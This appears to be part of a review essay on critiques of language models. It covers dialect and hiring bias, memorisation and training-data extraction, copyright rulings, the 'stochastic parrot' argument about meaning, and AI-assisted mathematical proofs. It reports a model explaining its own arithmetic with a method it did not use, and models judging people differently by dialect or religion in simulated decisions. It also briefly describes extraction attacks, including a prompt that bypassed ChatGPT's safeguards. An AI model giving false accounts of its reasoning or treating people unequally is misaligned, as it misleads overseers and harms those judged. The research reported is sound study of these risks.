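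The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 is the most informative, because OpenAI trained only GPT-3.5 with human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of the adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Shown text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback made the open descriptions much more favorable, but the small change in the second row could easily be due to chance. The adjectives that models attached to African American English, such as "lazy" and "stupid", were closest to those that American students chose for Black people in a 1933 survey. Larger models processed the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, one of the few results that tie a prejudice directly to model size.

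Hofmann and colleagues argue that people recognise and remove open racism when they filter data and rate replies, but that few notice prejudice against a dialect. The rating process may also add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to predict human ratings often give lower scores to text in African American English.

The study also had the models decide hypothetical court cases in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When sentencing murderers, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English. Most of the results behind these averages come from GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, small models unlikely to be used for such decisions,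 although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same tendency. The experiment is good evidence that dialect can influence a model's decision, but a poor guide to the size of the effect in a case with real evidence.

Dialect prejudice persists in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated African American English worse even when they rated one tweet at a time, and the gap grew when they were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking candidates. Other versions of Meta's model did not consistently show this growth. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further, although the work of Hofmann and colleagues would suggest the opposite. Training a model to give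 both versions the same score reduced the gap for some traits when it rated tweets separately, but did not reliably do so when it compared them side by side.

### Hiring and other decisions

Early critics most often used job applications as their example of an allocational harm. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a real precedent, a 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Researchers now test language models with a method that economists developed to test human employers. They submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

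Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 for racial bias in hiring. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to one applicant at a time. The test used about 6,000 real job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically White name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave both applicants in a pair the same answer 94% of the time. In the other pairs, it said yes only to the White applicant 953 times and only to the Black applicant 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points over all pairs. A large field experiment with human recruiters at big American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

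None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and the gap in the other six was weak or indistinguishable from zero. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

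This reversal shows that models do not simply pass on the prejudice of web text. Gao and colleagues think that developers' training after pre-training first overcorrected and then became more precise. This is plausible, but they did not examine that training, and one model from 2023 is a weak baseline. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* also cites two studies from 2024 in which race and gender affected how language models treated applicants. One of them found many of the same disparities as in older software.

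The audit may also have missed prejudice that appears under other conditions. Its applicants differed in name but not in dialect, and the models never compared two of them directly. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined CV summaries written by models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed stable, and bias was concentrated in the evaluative wording. Such wording might influence a recruiter who reads the summary, but a yes-or-no answer contains none.

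Gao and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and reasoning may have a large effect on bias. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested six leading models with 1,200 prompts, including simulated decisions about loans, refugee claims, hiring and the removal of online posts. Reasoning strengthened the association between Muslims and violence by 12% to 34% compared with a direct answer. In the simulated decisions, the models' treatment of Muslims and non-Muslims with identical evidence differed by 9 to 22 percentage points, far more than any gap in the hiring audit. Recent news about a conflict strengthened the bias further, and instructions that reduced bias in ordinary text had little effect on decisions.

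All these audits use invented people, so they cannot measure how many real applicants have lost a job or a loan. Court cases may eventually provide that evidence. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face a class action over its screening software, which most of the largest American companies use. The applicants who sued say that it discriminated against Black people, women and older workers.

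## How models store and reveal their training text

Training lowers the penalty a model gets for assigning low probability to the text that comes next, including details that no general rule could predict. Suppose a web page gives a seven-digit phone number after a person's name. A model that has learned only what phone numbers look like gives each digit a probability of about one in ten, for a penalty of 2.3 per digit, or about 16 for the whole number. Training can lower that penalty only by making those digits more likely after that name. A single occurrence changes the parameters slightly, but if the number appears fifty times, the changes add up. Larger models probably have more room for such details, although researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises some passages and not others.

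A language model can memorise passages of its training text even if its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is almost the same on that text as on new text. If a model memorised one passage in a thousand so well that its loss there fell to zero, its average would fall by only 0.1%. Many researchers thought that large models would memorise very little because the two averages were so close. For GPT-2 they differed by about 10%.

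A long word-for-word match is good evidence of memorisation, because the chance of producing a passage is the product of the chances of producing each token in turn. Even a model that gives every token of a 50-token passage a 90% chance will reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%).

### Planted secrets

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested for memorisation by planting secrets in training data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a model on it with about 600,000 parameters, too few to store all the text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

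To measure the effect, they planted a random nine-digit number and ranked it among all the numbers they could have planted, by the probability the model gave each. They defined

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

With a billion possible numbers, a secret that ranks first has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. The researchers' planted number ranked first. The second-ranked number differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less likely.

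The model memorised the secrets early in training, well before it reached its best performance, so the usual explanation for memorisation, that a model has trained for too long, did not apply. In another test, two ways of training a model gave nearly the same accuracy but very different amounts of memorisation, so a developer who checks only accuracy will not notice the problem. The researchers also recovered credit card numbers from a model trained on the emails of the energy company Enron. Google used their test on Smart Compose, a Gmail feature trained on millions of users' messages.

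### Passages recovered from GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 would reproduce text from its training data that researchers had not planted there. They used GPT-2 to generate 600,000 short texts and looked for those to which it gave an unusually high probability compared with another measure, such as a smaller model's prediction. They checked 1,800 candidates by web search, and OpenAI compared them with the training data. These checks confirmed that GPT-2 had memorised 604 of them.

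Most of the 604 passages were harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and software licences. Not counting news stories, 46 contained people's names. Contact details appeared in 32, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's name, postal and email addresses, and phone and fax numbers. Another listed the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

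The 604 passages are about 0.1% of everything GPT-2 generated for the study. This is a minimum, since the researchers inspected only 1,800 texts. The figure suggests that an ordinary user would occasionally see memorised text without trying to.

The study also gave early evidence that larger models memorize more, and that repeated text is more likely to be memorized. One page in the training data listed Reddit links, some of them many times. The largest GPT-2 could reproduce every link that occurred at least 33 times, but none of those the researchers tried that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced no links without extra help, and with help it reproduced only one, which occurred 359 times. These were a handful of links from a single page, so the threshold of 33 is not a general rule.

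### Size, repetition and longer prompts

Researchers needed models whose training data they could search to make better estimates. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection called The Pile. They prompted each model with the start of a passage from The Pile and counted the passage as memorised if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

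Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages that models had memorised by 19 percentage points. Models were also more likely to reproduce passages that occurred more often in the training data. The largest model reproduced 33% of passages when given a 50-token prompt and 65% when given 450 tokens. These percentages are high because the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. Based on a random sample, the largest model had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

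A larger model might be better at guessing predictable text, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on The Pile. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were text such as number sequences and stock phrases. This rules out good guessing as the main explanation. *Shared Path* (2025) found the same effects of size and prompt length in multilingual models, except that the largest model in one family memorised less than expected.

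The effect of prompt length is partly reassuring, because someone who needs most of a document to recover the rest learns little by doing so. But a developer who tests a model with short prompts will miss much of what it has stored.

### Whether public data can do new harm

Bender and colleagues cite the GPT-2 study and add that training only on public documents does not remove the risk. They argue that collecting someone's information and "providing another avenue to its discovery" can do additional harm even if the information is already on the web.

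The opposing view is that a model trained on public pages reveals nothing that a search engine would not. The GPT-2 study gives this view some support. The researchers chose GPT-2 partly because its training data were public, called their attacks on it "not particularly severe", and easily found most of the memorised text through Google. A search engine is also a better way to find a particular person's phone number.

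But the study also describes harms that a search engine does not cause in the same way. The person whose address the model revealed had posted it as a contact for a software project, and a chatbot might give it to a stranger who asked about something else. Privacy scholars call this a breach of contextual integrity, meaning that information has left the setting for which someone shared it. GPT-2 also reproduced pages that their owners had since taken down, and deleting a page does not remove it from a model. In one text about a real murder, it named the victim of an unrelated shooting as the murderer. For most people the added risk from public data is probably small, but it is not zero, and the objection does not apply to private data such as emails.

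### Removing duplicates and adding noise

Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so removing repeated text before training helps, but developers can easily miss some of it. OpenAI removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's data, but this left links that were repeated hundreds of times within one document. Repeated text is especially hard to remove from email, because each reply quotes the messages before it, so a link sent once can appear dozens of times. The 2022 study also found some memorisation of passages with only a few copies, so even thorough removal would not be enough.

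Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, it requires that for any one training example and any possible outcome of training,

P(outcome with the example) ≤ *e*^ε × P(outcome without it)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means the finished model can depend less on that example. To limit this dependence, a developer restricts how far each example can change the parameters and adds random noise to the changes. *The Secret Sharer* tested this defence alongside common remedies such as stopping training early, and only this one eliminated the problem.

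However, the guarantee covers only one example, and a person's details may appear in several. With ε = 0.5, a single page can make an outcome at most 1.65 times as likely. For a phone number on 20 pages, the limit is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000 times, which gives little protection. A developer could instead treat everything about one person as a single example, but web text is not labelled by person. The noise also makes training slower and the model less accurate, particularly on rare patterns. As of 2020, the developers of GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5 had not used the method.

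Developers of chatbots have relied more on training models to refuse and on filtering their output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that these protections were fragile. They found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training text at 150 times its normal rate. The model still contained the memorised text, although its developers had made that text harder to extract.

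### From private details to whole books

The early papers treated memorisation mainly as a matter of privacy. Bender and colleagues' passage on it discusses personal information and does not mention copyright. The GPT-2 study came closer to the copyright question. Its researchers recovered 1,450 lines of one program's source code and remarked that the authorship notices and terms of use were almost always missing from the code they extracted. They also disputed a 2020 comment to the US patent office by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the copying of any given work was probably "at most, *de minimis*", or too slight to matter legally. The early researchers had found that models can reproduce their training text, which is now central to much of the copyright dispute, but they did not predict the dispute. Their averages also could not show how much of a particular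 author's work a model contained.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this book by book. They tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Moving through each book a few characters at a time, they took 50 tokens as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. The table shows what share of each of two books falls within passages above a given probability.

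| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

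Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers used it to generate an almost perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from the book's first few words. Models probably memorise more of popular books because websites quote them often. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models' training, and the only memorised text they found was copyright notices and famous quotations.

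Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack, but they can also reproduce books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs they recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini or Grok. The settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most runs with other books recovered 10% or less. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run cost $2.44.

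### Memorisation in court

A German court has given the clearest ruling that memorisation is copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors that ChatGPT had reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025 on its claims for an injunction, disclosure and damages. It dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

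In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found infringing copies of song lyrics both in ChatGPT's answers and in the model itself. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court did not extend this exception to memorising lyrics and reproducing them. The court accepted that developers cannot easily remove text from a trained model, but still made them responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

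OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still open on 31 July 2026, when the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that GEMA had also won most of its case against Suno, whose model generates songs. The same Munich court compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files, which are copies of a work even though they store it imperfectly. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that this contradicts a British ruling of November 2025 in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The Suno ruling was not final either. The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of the questions for the whole Union. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court referred in its OpenAI judgment to a Hungarian case pending there, C-250/25.

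By January 2026, American courts had decided two lawsuits over language models, and held in both that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in both cases noted that the authors who sued had not shown the models reproducing substantial parts of their books. The rulings therefore leave open what should happen to a model that has been shown to contain a book. Cooper and colleagues argue that such a model may itself be an infringing copy, and that a court could order its destruction, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. But their results make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because how much a model memorises varies from book to book. Meta's model, for example, had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, after whom the lawsuit against Meta is named.

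## The argument that language models do not understand language

Emily Bender and her co-authors think that language models do not understand the sentences they write, even though most of those sentences are new rather than memorised and many make sense. This view gave the Stochastic Parrots paper its title. Their reasoning comes from an earlier paper about what anyone, however clever, could learn from text alone.

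### Learning from form

*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces it to a blog post in 2018, a response, and a long argument on Twitter. Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, then set out their case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which won an award at the field's main conference. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as ink, sounds or bytes. Meaning is a relation, which they write as M ⊆ E × I. It is a set of pairs, each joining an expression *e* to a communicative intent *i*, or what a speaker wants to achieve by using it. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. Someone who says "it's cold in here" may want the window shut, and the window is not a piece of language. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

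1. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
2. The text used to train a language model contains only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples that show only one side of it.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller compare a language model trained only on text to a program that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen what any of it does when it runs. They don't think it could work out a program's output. They argue that more text or a larger model would not help, because the problem is the kind of data. Their conclusion does not cover systems that learn from something more, such as training sets that mark how a passage relates to a question about it.

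### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts to answer A in B's place.

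The deception works at first because small talk needs only familiar kinds of replies. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O has never come across a coconut or a rope, but it can send the kind of praise that B gave A's earlier inventions. A may well be satisfied, since people readily find meaning in a fitting reply. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O does not know what bears or sticks are and has no earlier reply to adapt, so it cannot help, and A will notice this if she survives.

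The story is persuasive partly because O has overheard only two people. A language model's training data contain many descriptions of bears and sticks, and advice from people who have met bears. Bender and Koller replied to this objection that people always have new things to say, so no stock of past exchanges could be large enough. That is a good answer if O memorises replies, but a weaker one if O works out general rules.

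Bender and Koller also tried the bear message on GPT-2, which gave no usable advice. It could not complete "Three plus five equals" either, and they argued that this problem was beyond any pure language model. That was the most definite prediction in their paper, and it was already wrong when they presented it. The GPT-3 paper, which came out a few weeks before the conference, reported that with some examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80% of the time.

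### What "stochastic parrot" says

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes at the end of a long sentence in which Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of "linguistic forms". "Forms" is Bender and Koller's term for the signal apart from what it is about. The model has "observed" these sequences in its training data, so the pieces come from other people. "Haphazardly" means that the model combines them into new text without a plan for the whole. It does so using "probabilistic information about how they combine", which is the list of probabilities for the next token, and "without any reference to meaning", which is the conclusion of Bender and Koller's 2020 argument.

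"Stochastic" means governed by chance, with definite probabilities. A stochastic parrot recombines what it has heard instead of just repeating it. If a model had only two tokens to choose from at each of 50 positions, it could write 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, different passages, most of which nobody would have written before. The phrase "stochastic parrot" therefore allows that language models can write new sentences, but it attributes their novelty to chance.

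The description only partly matches how language models work. Apart from memorised passages, a model stores parameters from which it computes probabilities, not sequences to stitch together. Chance isn't essential either, since a program that always picks the most likely token uses no randomness and can still write coherent text.

Bender and colleagues add that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". This goes further than saying that the training data contain only form, because it is a claim about the model's internal workings, which researchers have since examined.

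### A test that BERT passed by a shortcut

When the paper came out, researchers had good evidence that models could score well on tests of understanding without understanding much. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT answered up to 77% of the questions correctly, only three points less than people with no training in the task.

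Niven and Kao found that the wording of the statements often hinted at the right answer. In 64% of the questions, only one of the two statements contained the word "not", and that statement was the right one 61% of the time. A program that always chose the statement with "not" in these questions and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. Other words also gave hints. BERT scored up to 71% even when it was given only the two statements, without the claim or the reason.

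They then added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the answers swapped, so that each word pointed to right and wrong answers equally often. After training on these balanced questions, BERT scored at most 53%, where guessing gives 50%. This is strong evidence that BERT had not learned to follow the arguments. But BERT was a small model by later standards, and the experiment does not show that a larger model could not learn to do so.

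### What text can teach about the world

Most replies to Bender and Koller dispute the third step of the argument. One side of a relation can reveal much about the other if the two have the same structure. For example, anyone with a ruler and compasses can draw a map from a table of distances between cities. The map may be rotated or mirrored, and a stranger couldn't tell from it which real place each dot stands for, but the layout will be right.

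Ordinary text seems to contain a lot of this kind of information. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the numbers inside Llama 2, a model trained on text.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill and colleagues (2021) proved some limits on what a learner can recover about meaning from text alone. In their idealised setting, a learner can see from the text which expressions have equal values. If each expression has the same value everywhere, the learner can reproduce all the relations between meanings. If values depend on context, as those of "she" and "here" do, the task can be impossible for any computer program. Natural languages are full of such words, though a model does not need a perfect solution to be useful.

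Other critics reject Bender and Koller's first step. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. People understand "unicorn" and "justice" without being able to point to either. On this view, whether a model understands a word depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and knowing how it was trained is not enough to determine that.

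Reference may also be easier to achieve than the octopus story suggests. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because others in his community could. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words might refer in the same way, since the words come from people who used them to talk about things.

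### Looking inside

The best-known evidence that predicting sequences can produce an internal picture of the world comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The model received each game only as a list of moves, without a board or rules, yet only about 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal. Memory cannot explain this, because the researchers trained another model without the games that opened with one particular move of the four possible, and it made hardly more mistakes on those games.

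Li and colleagues then trained a second program to work out the position on the board from the model's internal numbers, and this program got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. When they altered those numbers to flip a disc, the model's next moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. The model was therefore using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found a much less accurate map in a model trained on New York taxi routes. The model nearly always gave valid directions, but the map they implied included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the model's accuracy fell to 67%.

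Researchers have since found similar intermediate steps in commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic prompted one for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It first activated an internal representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the output became "Sacramento". When the model added 36 and 59, one part estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. But when they asked how it had done this, its explanation was that it carried the one, the method taught in school textbooks. The explanation imitated what people write instead of describing the method the model had used, which is the kind of imitation the word "parrot" suggests.

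*Automation Without Understanding* (Park 2026) describes a simpler case, a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, which is like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network had turned addition into rotation. On the clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which ends at the same position as 60°, or 2. Nobody had taught the network this method, and the symbols it received had no meaning for it beyond how they combined. Park also warns that no general theory yet explains how large networks form concepts, and that the researchers recognised this method only because they already knew the mathematics. These studies refute the claim that models have no internal model of anything, but nobody yet knows how much of a large model works this way.

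### Training on more than text

The argument's second step no longer describes the leading models. Developers now train them on pictures with captions, on people's ratings of their answers, and on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, this would be like giving the octopus a camera and having A tell it which replies were useless. Their argument does not apply to a system trained this way, though that doesn't prove that it understands.

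The change makes it harder to tell from recent models what a model can learn from text alone. Although the models of 2026 are more representative of the systems people use, GPT-3 is better evidence on this question, because it could add numbers in 2020, when OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

### An open problem with no answer key

An unsolved mathematical problem is a good test of understanding in one respect, because its wording can't contain clues to an answer that nobody knows. Niven and Kao showed that a model can exploit such clues in questions whose answers people already know.

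In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, each interior point has four neighbours one step away. Shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit can give more pairs. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point far enough from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in even more ways to make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the count was at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

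OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction places *n* points so that at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs are a unit distance apart, for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and tried it on this problem as part of a larger collection. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the proof and gave a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

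Most experts had believed Erdős, so a system that echoed the prevailing view would have tried to prove the conjecture. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, reports that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample. It moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then became methodical once it reached the one that worked. "Haphazardly" might describe the early part of that search, but not the proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that arrived at the same central construction without internet access, after 15 rounds of exploration, so the result was not just luck.

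### How new the ideas were

The nine mathematicians disagree about how original the disproof is. The model replaced the whole numbers behind Erdős's grid with a series of increasingly complicated number systems. Thomas Bloom considers this a natural generalisation in hindsight, though far from trivial. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Shankar thinks the disproof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas".

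Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how much help an expert would need to find it. If the necessary hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is about 2^*k* + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. In this case the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the known construction, and to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that these hints are fairly short in total. He was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, since proving the conjecture would probably have taken a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the field's leading journal without hesitation.

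Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine could have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together and told them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do that. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one and failed, and he warns against calling a finished proof obvious. Part of the difficulty, Sawin explains, is that the most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid gives the same result whichever number system one picks, so nothing in it suggests trying a series of them.

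A later result seems more original. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She found the paper horribly written and its citations often irrelevant, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", where she had expected a more natural one. It would be odd to call that stitching together what others had written, unless the same is said of most human mathematics.

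### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is roughly the claim that the number of primes up to *n* is within about √*n* of what would be expected if each whole number *x* had a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after several checking programs had accepted the proof and two comparison tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

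The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is far more famous than the unit distance disproof, but it is weaker evidence about what a model can do by itself. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about language models, stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge guided the work for months and relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which people had written over many years. Marcus doubts that the success will carry over to fields where computers cannot check the answers. He is right that this proof was a collaboration. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But Marcus's point about collaboration does not apply to the unit distance disproof, which the model produced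 in one go, or to most of the October results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt.

A defender of Bender and Koller could also point out that a Lean checker works purely on form. It tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of what the symbols stand for. Perhaps mathematics is the one subject in which form is enough. But finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and the unit distance proof was written in ordinary mathematical prose that people had to read and follow.

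Hardly anyone understands the Riemann proof yet. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that this one gives none. Rubinstein's attempt to write a readable account with the help of three AI systems was 265 pages long by 22 November and still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. But this complaint is about what people have learned, and doesn't show that the proof contains no ideas. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had managed to understand an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

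### Ability, novelty and meaning

People who cite these results against the "stochastic parrot" argument often do not separate claims about what models can do, whether they can produce anything new, and whether they understand.

The claim about ability is that a system without access to meaning will fail at tasks that seem to require it, as the octopus fails with the bear. This is false for at least a wide range of tasks. GPT-3 showed that a pure language model could do simple sums, and the unit distance disproof shows that current models can do some research mathematics. Wood cautions that one published success leaves out all the times a model has claimed a proof and been wrong. Those failures bear on how reliable models are, but a single correct proof is enough to show the ability.

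The results also refute the claim that models only rearrange what people have already written, unless "rearrange" is broad enough to include applying known tools to a problem where nobody had thought to use them. The unit distance disproof used known tools in a new way, and the Unique Games proof apparently introduced a new tool.

Proving a theorem does not refute the claim about meaning, because a theorem cannot show what its author's words relate to outside language. Whether the claim matters depends on how meaning is defined. If meaning lies in the relations among concepts, as Piantadosi and Hill think, then a model that uses the concept of a number field correctly throughout a long original proof has a good grasp of what it means. If meaning requires a link to something outside language, mathematics is an awkward case for humans as well as models, because no mathematician has ever seen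 an infinite tower of number fields, and most learned about them from books and lectures. Bender and Koller could reply that people build up to such ideas from counting real things and talking with teachers who mean what they say. That is reasonable, but it makes the required link very indirect, and a model trained on text by those same teachers might have such a link too.

### Whether the phrase is only a description

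In a May 2026 Medium post, Bender answered that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. If she is right, no proof could refute it, including the Riemann proof six months later.

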